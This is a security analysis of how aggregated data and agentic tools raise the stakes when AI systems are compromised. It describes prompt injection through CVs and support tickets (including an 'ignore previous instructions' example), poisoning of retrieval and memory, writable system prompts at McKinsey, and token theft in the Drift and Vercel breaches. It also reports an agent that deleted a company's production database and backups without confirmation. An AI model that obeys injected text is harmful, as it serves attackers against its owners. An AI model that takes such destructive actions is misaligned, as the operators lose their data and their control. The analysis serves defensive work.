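# Security risks of aggregated data and agentic capability in AI systems

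## What an attacker gains by compromising an AI system

Many organisations now use AI systems to search their own records, and often also to send messages, change files or pay out money. As with any computer system, planning security starts with how likely a compromise is and how much damage it would do. A system is compromised when an attacker reads, alters or steers it, whether by breaking in, stealing credentials or planting text that the system reads. Both the likelihood and the damage depend heavily on what the system can access, how predictably it behaves and what it can do without a person's approval.

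### The parts of a deployed system

The system's central component is a language model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text in response to the text it receives. On its own it can only write. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a language model can write a travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel.

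R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* divides an agent into perception, reasoning, action and memory. A finer division is more useful for security because an attacker compromises particular components. The developer's *instructions*, or system prompt, are plain prose that the model receives with every conversation and that sets out what it should do and refuse. A *retrieval store* is an indexed collection of documents that the model searches to answer questions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Memory* keeps notes from one session to the next. *Tools* are functions of other software that the model can call, and many developers connect them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that the AI company Anthropic proposed in November 2024. The model accesses each tool with an *access token*, a digital key that lets one application use another on a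 user's behalf without a password. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing these tokens.

In a hypothetical example, a company's customer-support assistant reads tickets, which anyone can send in, and writes replies. To do this, it searches 200,000 customer records through one service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. Staff also use the assistant, though each of them normally sees only 2,000 records. The assistant can also issue up to 500 refunds a day of up to 200 euros each, for a maximum of 100,000 euros a day. What an attacker gains depends on which part of the assistant they control.

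| Part | In the support assistant | What control of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads each ticket and picks the next step | Influence over replies and over the choice of tools |
| Instructions | Refund policy and rules for replies | A lasting change of behaviour towards every customer |
| Retrieval store | Help articles and old tickets | Past complaints to read, or false answers to plant |
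| Memory | Notes on open cases | A planted note that returns in later sessions |
| Tools | Record search, replies, refunds | Customer data and money |
| Access token | Key to the service account | All 200,000 records, without going through the model |

### Ways in

The oldest way to compromise an AI system is through an ordinary software flaw. In February 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, used its own attacking agent against Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses at which software accepts requests), 22 of which required no login. One of these wrote users' searches to a database. The application handled the search terms safely, but it inserted the names of the data fields directly into a command in SQL, the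 language programs use to query databases. This allowed *SQL injection*, in which an attacker inserts commands where the software expects data. Over fifteen attempts, error messages revealed more of the command's structure, until the agent received live data. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages.

There is stronger evidence that the flaw existed than for how much data the agent could have taken. CodeWall has a product to sell, and Promptfoo, a vendor of testing tools for AI applications, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can reconstruct the type of flaw but not every step. McKinsey had closed the open endpoints by 2 March, a day after CodeWall notified it. McKinsey reported no evidence of access to client data beyond the test, according to Wharton's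 *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026).

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can skip most of this work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys and tokens where organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The attacker can then act under the agent's name without using the model, so the model's instructions don't constrain him, and the logs show only activity by a trusted account.

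An attacker who can't break into an AI system may still be able to change the data it learns from or looks up. The Five Eyes guide uses the term *data poisoning* for corrupt training data that degrades or biases an agent's decisions. An attacker can also poison the retrieval store or the memory, without waiting for anyone to train a model. In the support assistant, one false help article saying that refunds need no proof of purchase might be enough. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four successful attacks on agents by research teams within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often criminals use them.

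*Prompt injection* is text, placed in material a model reads, that makes the model do what an attacker wants instead of what its owner wants. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that scores CVs (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's document as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them. For the same reason, a complete fix may never come.

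An attacker can extract customer data from the support assistant by submitting a ticket. The ticket complains about a late parcel and includes a request, disguised as a company instruction, to put the last fifty customers' addresses in the reply. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the code. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack on agents. Tools in development are weaker evidence than measured losses, but they suggest that prompt injection is more than an academic concern.

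### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort the possible harm under these three headings.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Wharton reports that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases without passwords or encryption that held data from the AI chat and voice agents of Sears Home Services, an American repair business. They contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, along with names, home addresses and phone numbers. Some recordings lasted hours and picked up household noise after the call had ended. Because the company had kept every interaction, the lack of password protection exposed all of them.

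Integrity means that data and software stay as their owner intends, and that only authorised people change them. Lilli's system prompts sat in the same database as its chat messages, and CodeWall says that a single command could have rewritten them. Consultants would then have kept asking for advice on financial models and acquisitions while an attacker's instructions shaped the answers. CodeWall did not report changing the prompts.

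Availability means that systems and data are there when people need them. An AI agent can disrupt it without an attacker. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, found mismatched credentials during a routine job. It then deleted the company's whole production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. An intruder with the same permission could have done the same damage on purpose.

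### Three features that change the consequences

*Expected annual loss* is the yearly probability of each harmful event multiplied by its cost, summed over all events. Three features of AI systems increase it by affecting different parts of the sum.

*Aggregation* means bringing data or access from many sources within reach of one system, so that one compromise exposes them together. It mainly increases the harm from a compromise. In the example, a thief can reach 2,000 customer records with one employee's password and 200,000 with the assistant's token. Aggregation probably also makes a compromise more likely, because user prompts, company documents and keys gathered in one place make an attractive target, as the Five Eyes guide notes. A database administrator's account has always had this kind of reach, but a sensible company lets very few people near it, whereas the assistant constantly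 reads text from strangers.

The second feature is that a model's outputs are *probabilistic*. The model assigns a likelihood to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. Identical requests can therefore lead to different actions, and the Five Eyes guide lists changes in the surrounding context and in outside inputs as further causes. This mostly affects the probability of harm. A malicious ticket that fails once may succeed later or with different wording, and passing a test is only indirect evidence of how the assistant will behave on the next run. Harm can also occur without an attacker, since models quite often make plausible-sounding mistakes. Unpredictability also somewhat increases the harm an incident does, because investigators can't count on replaying it to see what went wrong.

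*Agentic capability* is what an agent can bring about, given both its permissions and the competence of its model. It makes a compromise more damaging by adding kinds of loss that a system which only reads and writes text can't cause directly. A compromised support assistant can leak records and mislead people, and if it has the refund tool, it can also send up to 100,000 euros a day out of the company. David C puts the impact of prompt injection in such a system at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to its tools. He treats the model as a *confused deputy*, a component with high privileges that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them.

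One scenario in the Five Eyes guide resembles the support assistant case. An organisation lets an agent sort customer-support tickets and look up account information, and adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises that component and, because the agent still relies on permissions it checked at start-up, can use account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agent is also poorly isolated from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker then reaches those too. The scenario is hypothetical, but none of its steps requires an unusual technique.

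Expected loss is the probability of a compromise times the damage it would do, so increases in the two multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee's account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If the account can reach 2,000 records, the expected exposure is 20 records a year. If it can reach 200,000, the expected exposure is 2,000. If reading strangers' text also makes compromise three times as likely, the figure rises to 6,000, which is 300 times the starting point. Refunds add a separate expected loss of 3% of 100,000 euros, or 3,000 euros, for each day that a fraud at the full limit would run before somebody stopped it.

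Aggregated data and agentic capability also make each other more useful to an attacker. For example, an attacker who can read order histories knows which refunds would look plausible, so he can do more with the refund tool than he could without the customer records.

Comparing the service account with a single employee's account understates the risk of the old arrangement, though. If a hundred employees each have access to a different 2,000 records, and each account has the same 1% chance of compromise, the expected loss is 2,000 records a year, the same as for one service account at 1%. But the company can lose much more in a bad year with the service account, because it can expose every record at once, while employees' accounts tend to leak a portion at a time. In practice the company carries both risks, because the assistant doesn't replace the employees' accounts.

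### The argument that AI systems are just IT systems

A company with a security programme could reasonably object that little of this is new, since an AI system is software with logins and databases, and the company already has procedures for those. The Five Eyes agencies write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", exposed to many of the same threats as other IT systems. The incidents largely support this. SQL injection, the way into Lilli, has been around for nearly thirty years, and leaving a database without a password, as at Sears, is a basic failure.

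MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports on an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which says that AI tools do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The tools let them attack more organisations, faster, which makes compromise more likely for every system an organisation runs, including those without AI.

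Wharton disagrees, arguing that AI "isn't just another application" because it takes in, retains and sometimes rewrites valuable data at scale. This isn't a very strong case for treating AI separately, since an ordinary customer database does most of those things. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, has a better argument. In remarks quoted by The Stack, he calls the Lilli flaws "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system" (AppSec is short for application security). But he regards Lilli's 95 writable system prompts as a different class of risk, because an attacker could quietly change how Lilli responds to every employee who uses it. Promptfoo similarly considers the entry point conventional and the *blast radius* specific to AI, meaning everything an attacker could read, change or trigger after compromising one component.

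Attackers have long tampered with program settings. Altering an AI system's prompt seems new in that a few changed sentences can tilt its advice on any subject users bring up, while each answer may still look reasonable. CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt leaves no log trail goes too far, because a database can record who changed what, and a company can compare its prompts with a saved copy.

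The agencies conclude that AI should be handled within the existing security framework, but warn that the autonomy and complexity of agents "can amplify conventional cyber risks". That seems right. Most of the support assistant's risks are common to any system, such as flaws in the code, a stolen token, or an account with more access than its task needs. The existing team can deal with these under existing budget headings. But even if a standard review found no problems with the code, token or logins, a stranger's ticket might still trigger a refund. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but they have no equivalent for a language model. The review therefore also has to establish what the assistant could do on a stranger's behalf and what that would cost.

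## Listing the data the system holds and can reach

The harm from a compromise depends first on the data an attacker finds, so the review starts with an inventory. Operators usually know which database an AI system searches, but they more often forget the copies it makes as it works, such as logs, indexes, saved notes and old exports. Wharton advises companies to map the data flows, prompt storage, logging and outside dependencies of every AI system they deploy, and to ask what would happen if an outsider got into each system.

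### What the system holds

One way to list the data is to follow a single request from start to finish and write down every place that keeps a copy. In the support assistant, a customer's ticket goes into a log, along with any attached photo or receipt. The software sends the text to the company that runs the model, which may keep its own copy. It also searches the retrieval store, adds what it finds to the prompt, and logs the model's answer. If the case stays open, the assistant saves a note to memory. Months later, a developer may export some tickets to test a new version and leave the file on a shared drive.

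For each place, the reviewer notes what it contains, how many people it concerns, how far back it goes, who can read it, who can change it and when somebody will delete it. With invented figures, the list for the support assistant might look like this:

| Data | In the support assistant | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and chat logs | 730,000 conversations from two years | Copies in debugging tools and at the model provider |
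| Uploaded files | 90,000 photos and receipts | Bank details visible in a picture |
| Retrieval store and embeddings | 3,000 help articles, 150,000 old tickets | Text the company has since deleted at the source |
| Memory | Notes on 4,000 open cases | The model's guesses about a customer |
| Instructions | The current system prompt and 12 older versions | Who can edit them |
| Stored secrets | Three access tokens | Copies in code, logs and tickets |
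| Training data | 20,000 tickets exported for a trial | The trial ended but the file is still there |
| Model weights | None, because the company rents its model | A self-hosted model that learned from tickets |

To fill the retrieval store, software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks, and turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "parcel never came" can find a ticket that says "delivery missing". People can't read embeddings directly, but the store usually keeps the original passages beside them, so anyone who copies the store also gets the documents. Deleting a ticket from the ticketing system doesn't remove its chunks from the store unless someone has linked the two systems to do that.

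*Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* counts weights and training data among seven data components, and warns policymakers against focusing only on whichever one is getting attention. A company that rents its model has no weights to protect, but a company that trains a model on its own tickets has to list both the tickets and the weights, because an attacker can sometimes recover training data from the trained model.

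The joint guidance on AI data security from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies (NSA, 2025) mentions this kind of extraction. It covers six stages, from planning a system to operating it, and concentrates on three risks: data from outside suppliers, poisoned data, and drift, in which inputs gradually diverge from the training data. Several of its ten recommended practices apply directly to the inventory. An organisation should record where its data came from, sort it by sensitivity, and generally protect an AI system's output at the same level as its input. A summary or an embedding of customer tickets would therefore generally need the same protection as the tickets themselves.

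The guidance also shows why an inventory should record where training data came from. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses rather than stored files. When one of the domains expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users download. According to NSA, an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to tamper with it for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. The remedy is to keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The risk matters a great deal to a company that trains models on web data, but very little to one that rents a model to answer tickets.

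Data that the system creates for itself is the hardest to find, because nobody designed a database for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes information that a system has collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered or acted upon, and argues that traditional data governance covers only the collected kind. These categories are the paper's own, not an established standard, but they make a useful checklist. For example, the support assistant might note that a customer "seems to be going through a divorce", even though the customer never said so and no form has a field for it. The note may be wrong and the assistant probably shouldn't have made it, but it still belongs in the inventory.

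### What the system can fetch

A second list covers data that the system doesn't store but has permission to retrieve. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports a rule that Rich Harang of the chipmaker Nvidia gave at a security conference: "if the LLM [large language model] can see it, the attacker can use it". The assistant might look up a few hundred customers on a normal day, but an attacker could try to make it look up any of the others.

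Design documents describe intended access, so it's better to log in as the service account and count the records it can read. This count may be larger than what the assistant's search tool displays. For example, the tool might show names, addresses and orders, while the account behind it can also read the bank details used for returns. A malicious ticket can extract only what the tool passes to the model, but someone who steals the access token can read everything the account can. The inventory should therefore give separate counts for the tool and the account, and name any outside vendor that holds such a token.

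In the running example, an employee's login reaches 2,000 customer records and the service account reaches 200,000, so the exposure from one compromised login rises a hundredfold. The reviewer then has to add the people whose data the system itself holds, counting each person once. Most of the 730,000 logged conversations come from the same 200,000 customers, so they add nobody new. But suppose the company has deleted 30,000 former customers from its database, while their tickets remain in the logs and the retrieval store. A full compromise would then expose 230,000 people, 115 times as many as an employee's login reaches. Deleting the old tickets, which is about the cheapest security measure the company could take, would bring the figure back to 200,000.

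The hundredfold figure measures how much one breach can expose, not how likely a breach is. The financial loss may not be a hundred times larger, because it depends on what each record is worth.

### Why a collection can be worth more than its parts

The simplest reason to list the data is its volume. According to Wharton, the open databases at Sears held more than four terabytes of chats and recordings. Most of these were probably dull on their own.

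Combined records can also reveal something that none of them reveals alone, which is known as the *mosaic effect*. In one ticket, a customer asks the support assistant's company to hold a parcel during a two-week holiday. An order shows that the same customer bought an expensive camera, and the customer record gives the address. A burglar who saw all three would know where to go and when. The Sears data carried a similar risk because it put names and phone numbers beside details of appliances, repairs and deliveries. A fraudster who knows which appliance broke and when the technician came could convincingly pose as the repair company.

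Governments have a formal version of this idea, *classification by compilation*. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, US officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that merits classification and isn't revealed by the separate items. This goes further than the rule in the NSA guidance, which gives an AI system's output the same level as its input. An assistant that summarises fifty harmless documents may produce something more sensitive than any of them, so the level of the inputs is best treated as a minimum for the output.

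The mosaic argument needs a limit, because almost any fact might combine with another to hurt someone, and a company that applied the argument to everything would restrict even its opening hours. The executive order sets a limit by requiring that the combination reveal an additional connection that is itself sensitive. A company can apply the same test by naming the inference it fears and who would want to make it. If nobody can name one, the collection probably needs only the level of protection given to its most sensitive item.

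Ordinary text also contains credentials. A customer puts a password in a complaint about a failed login, or an engineer pastes an access key into a chat to ask why it doesn't work. The monitoring company Datadog warns that a retrieval system can reveal overlooked secrets in its answers. If one in 10,000 of the support assistant's logged conversations contained a working password, the log would hold 73 passwords, and each might open a system that isn't in the inventory.

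There is now decent evidence of how thieves use such credentials. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos planted fake secrets in two million prompts and sent the prompts to AI providers. No legitimate system would use these secrets, so any attempt to use one showed that somebody had seen the prompt. Each secret went to one provider in a single request, which let the researchers work out where it had leaked. They found signs of breaches at three providers. In the worst case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves took a couple of hundred keys to Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, adds that the thieves looked for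 stored files and further secrets, and created their own accounts so they could return.

Dragos sells security products, and its prompts travelled partly through resellers and marketplaces, so the experiment doesn't give a breach rate for the large providers. It does show that people who steal prompts look for keys in them and quickly use any they find. Moore also found that some providers ignored settings meant to stop them from keeping prompts. The inventory should therefore still list the provider's copy even when retention is turned off in the settings.

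The index helps an intruder as much as it helps the staff. A thief who stole a disorganised archive used to face weeks of reading. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told The Stack in early 2025 how Lilli spared consultants this work. The firm had turned its knowledge into embeddings, which Lilli searched by meaning and by keyword. It then ranked the results, filtered them for relevance and wrote an answer with links to the sources. Anyone who gets into such a system can ask it for unannounced mergers, and an intruder in the support assistant can ask for every ticket that mentions a new bank account. A thief who copies only the underlying files doesn't get the index, but he can build his own with the same kind of software.

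### What CodeWall reported at McKinsey

Lilli held almost every kind of data in the inventory. Besides the 46.5 million chat messages, CodeWall reports 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 3.68 million chunks of research with their storage locations, and more than 266,000 vector stores (collections of embeddings) at OpenAI. It also lists 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces, from which an outsider could learn how the firm organises its work with AI.

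McKinsey has confirmed much less. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, acknowledges a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement gives no figures and doesn't mention staff accounts, internal messages or system prompts.

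CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone not involved in the test, distinguishes between data an intruder could have reached, data he opened and data he copied out. CodeWall's figures seem to describe the data that could have been reached, while McKinsey's denial concerns the data that was opened. The commentary also notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of scope, so its totals may be row counts taken from the database's metadata. An agent could have learned that a table had 46.5 million rows while reading only a few of them.

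A rough calculation suggests that the claimed number of messages is plausible. CodeWall says Lilli launched in 2023 and handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. Over 38 months, the longest period possible, that rate gives 19 million prompts, or 38 million messages if each prompt got one reply. The claimed total is somewhat higher, but the monthly figure is a minimum. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended his post before publication. If so, they had a chance to correct the numbers, although McKinsey hasn't publicly endorsed them.

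The claim about files is weaker. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, CodeWall obtained a list of 728,000 file names, and a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored elsewhere and were "never at risk". OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, also refers to file names. CodeWall wrote that the names alone were sensitive and that direct download links existed for anyone who knew where to look, but it didn't report opening the documents. "File records" is therefore the safest description. Exposing these records can still do damage, since a file name may reveal both a client and a deal.

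The claim that there were 95 writable system prompts also needs correcting. CodeWall counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model, covering both system prompts and model settings. Commentators, including Wharton, reported these as 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall says Lilli's prompts were in the database its agent could write to, but it doesn't say how many there were.

| Question | CodeWall's claim | What others have said | Status |
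|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a serious flaw? | Yes, open to anyone without a login | McKinsey acknowledged a vulnerability and fixed it | Vulnerability confirmed, details from CodeWall |
| Could an intruder read the chats? | Yes, 46.5 million messages | McKinsey gave no figure | Plausible, from CodeWall alone |
| Could he open the files? | 728,000 files, with download links | A person close to McKinsey denied any risk to the files | Disputed |
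| Could he rewrite the instructions? | Yes, with a single command | McKinsey's statement doesn't address it | Plausible, from CodeWall alone |
| Did anyone access client data? | The chats covered client work | McKinsey found no evidence of access | No public evidence that anyone did |

The claim about instructions, if correct, is the most serious on the list. In such a system, the software fetches the system prompt from the database and places it before each user's question. The model cannot tell whether the owner or an intruder wrote the prompt, so altering one row can change the answers every user gets from then on. Because this change doesn't involve a software release, the checks a company runs before a release don't happen.

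CodeWall describes several uses for an altered prompt besides biased advice. An attacker could remove the assistant's rules about what to refuse. He could also tell the assistant to include confidential details in its answers, which consultants might then paste into documents for other clients. The leak would continue even after the original vulnerability was fixed, because the altered prompt would stay in place until somebody checked it against a clean copy.

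The same thing could happen to the support assistant at a smaller scale. Its prompt requires proof of purchase for a refund. An attacker who can edit the prompt could delete that requirement, and the assistant would start approving refunds for anyone who asks, up to the daily limit. The attacker would not need access to the customer records or the token. The inventory should therefore record who can change each store as well as who can read it. A review that looks only at confidentiality would put the system prompt near the bottom of the list, because the prompt may contain nothing secret.

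### One well-defended store or many weak ones

There is also a good case for centralizing a company's data, even though the risks of aggregation might suggest keeping it scattered. A company can afford to patch, encrypt and monitor one central database properly, but not a hundred spreadsheets on a hundred laptops, which it may not even know exist.

In the earlier comparison, a hundred employees' accounts and one service account had the same expected exposure, 2,000 records a year, because every account had the same 1% chance of compromise. Consolidating data into one store reduces expected exposure if that store is less likely to be breached than each of the scattered stores, as a well-defended store should be. If its yearly breach probability is 0.5%, expected exposure halves to 1,000 records. The chance of at least one breach in a year also falls to 0.5%, from 63% for a hundred independent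 stores at 1% each.

As with the service account, a bad year is much worse when all the records are in one place. If losing them all at once does three times as much damage per record as losing a small batch, *q* has to be below a third of *p*, and 0.5% is no longer low enough. A company that could survive many small leaks but not one enormous one should demand an even lower *q*. Scattered stores have less of an advantage, however, if they share an administrator's password or the same unpatched software, because one attack can then open all of them and the company has the drawbacks of both arrangements.

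Consolidation also has to replace the old stores. If the hundred weak ones stay in use beside the new one, the expected exposures add up to 3,000 records a year, which is more than before. This often happens in AI projects, because an assistant usually gets a new index built from existing systems that stay in use.

The central store must also stay well defended once the assistant is connected to it. If reading strangers' tickets makes a compromise three times as likely, as in the earlier example, a store's chance of compromise rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and it loses its advantage over the scattered stores. A large security budget doesn't guarantee a low *q* either. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw in Lilli for more than two years.

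Keeping data in a single store makes sense when the store is harder to break into, when it replaces the weaker copies, and when the company could survive losing all of it. Even then, no single login needs access to everything. If the person close to McKinsey is right, Lilli's database held the names of the files, while the files themselves were behind a separate barrier that wasn't breached. The support assistant's company could similarly keep its 200,000 records in one database and let the assistant open only the record of the customer whose ticket it is answering.

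## Tracing the access that suppliers hold

Restricting the assistant's own login doesn't help much if another company has access to the same records. Suppliers often have this access because a tool that summarises tickets or drafts emails has to read the records it works from. The inventory therefore needs to list every outside company that can reach the data and what each could do there.

### How a tool gets and keeps access

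Suppose a support manager signs up for an outside AI tool that summarises customer complaints. The tool sends her to the login page of her company's ticketing system, where she enters her password and a second factor, such as a code on her phone. A consent screen then lists the *scopes* the tool requests, which are named permissions such as reading tickets or sending email. When she clicks "Allow", the ticketing system issues tokens that grant the tool those permissions.

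The access token typically expires within hours, so OAuth usually adds a *refresh token*. This lasts much longer, often until somebody revokes it, and the tool uses it to get new access tokens without asking the manager again. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that the tool's maker stores both kinds of token on its own servers. A popular supplier can therefore hold working tokens for hundreds of companies in one place.

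The system checked the manager's identity before issuing the tokens, but it doesn't check again each time someone uses one. Most tokens also work from any computer, so a thief who copies them needs neither her password nor her phone. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), such tokens still work after a password change, and companies rarely review them after first approving them. Resetting the manager's password, the usual response to a suspicious login, may leave the thief's access intact until someone revokes the tokens themselves.

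The scopes determine how much a thief can reach with a stolen token. In the running example, suppose the supplier of the summary tool has a 2% chance each year of losing its customers' tokens. If the company's token opens all 200,000 customer records, the tool adds 4,000 records a year to the expected exposure, on top of the 6,000 from the assistant. A summary of last month's complaints might need the tickets of only 20,000 customers, and a token limited to those would add 400 records a year.

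### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and collect sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, a service where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers, describes how attackers used Drift's access tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attackers then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the database service Snowflake.

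Salesloft describes how the attackers got the tokens in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had granted. Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. A later summary of the investigation adds that the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to search for secrets and took environment variables. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account. The summary doesn't explain it either, so a buyer can't tell which precaution would have kept the attackers out.

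The number of victims is uncertain. Google's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. His colleague Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's figure covers only potential victims, though later articles often give 700 as the number of companies that lost data. The count of 22 is surely too low, since many companies would rather not announce a breach.

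One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published an unusually detailed timeline. It had Drift on its website and kept its support tickets in Salesforce. The attackers logged in on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records, studying how the support team worked and checking how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in tickets, but some had done so. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let programs use its services) in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

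On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Google says the attacks stopped. That was three days too late to protect Cloudflare, which heard of the problem only on 23 August and notified its customers on 2 September. Salesloft had at first said that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google mailboxes. Google then advised customers to treat every token held by Drift as potentially stolen. A company whose supplier suffers a breach should probably treat all the supplier's tokens this way from the first day, since reconnecting a tool is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of waiting for the supplier to find out what the thieves took.

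### Context.ai and Vercel

The victims in the Salesloft case had chosen to use the product. In the spring of 2026, however, an attacker reached customers of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool that most of them had probably never heard of.

The tool was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai released in June 2025 for individual users. Its AI agents could build documents and presentations and act in the user's other applications. Context.ai says in its *Security Update* (2026) that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" on the consent screen. It adds that Vercel's own Google settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but if the settings did allow this, an administrator could have prevented it.

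Trend Micro traces the start of the attack to February 2026, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole his login details, reportedly after he downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox. In March the attacker used the login details to enter Context.ai's cloud environment and copied users' tokens. Context.ai noticed the intruder that month, hired a forensics firm, told one customer and shut the environment down, but shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it. Context.ai learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken tokens as well.

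According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the stolen access to take over the employee's Google account and then his Vercel account. The attacker then moved through Vercel's internal systems to customers' *environment variables*, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and where developers often keep database passwords and access keys. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, said that it affected a limited subset of customers, and later found a small number of further compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply-chain attack, because the attacker went from a supplier to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers.

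The damage depended on whether customers had marked their variables as "sensitive". Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all variables at rest (on disk). Trend Micro's analysis attributes to Rauch the claim that ordinary variables were not encrypted, but it also quotes him saying the opposite. Vercel's announcement of the feature, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, supports the statement that all variables are encrypted.

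Marking a variable as sensitive changed who could see its decrypted value. Vercel's software decrypted an ordinary variable for anyone with the right access to the project, including an attacker who had gained that access. It decrypted a sensitive variable only while building the customer's application, and nobody could read the value back after saving it. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals the disk, but not against an attacker who has an authorised user's access. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026) reports that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read sensitive values.

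Developers had to mark variables as sensitive one at a time, and many evidently didn't. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project holds 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects might have had to make this choice up to 1,500 times. Vercel has since changed the default. According to its release notes, its command-line tool now treats new variables as sensitive unless the developer opts out, except those used only in development. Developers using its web dashboard now choose between a readable "Config" and a write-only "Secret", according to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*. Variables created by another company's integration still take extra work, because the customer has to disconnect the integration, replace the keys and reconnect it.

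Customers may also have been at risk before the disclosure. Trend Micro mentions a Vercel customer who received a warning from OpenAI about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure. He said the key existed only in Vercel. This is one person's report and doesn't show what Vercel knew at the time. But OpenAI sends such warnings when it finds a key somewhere public, so a company that gets one should check every supplier that stores the key.

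### What would have reduced the losses

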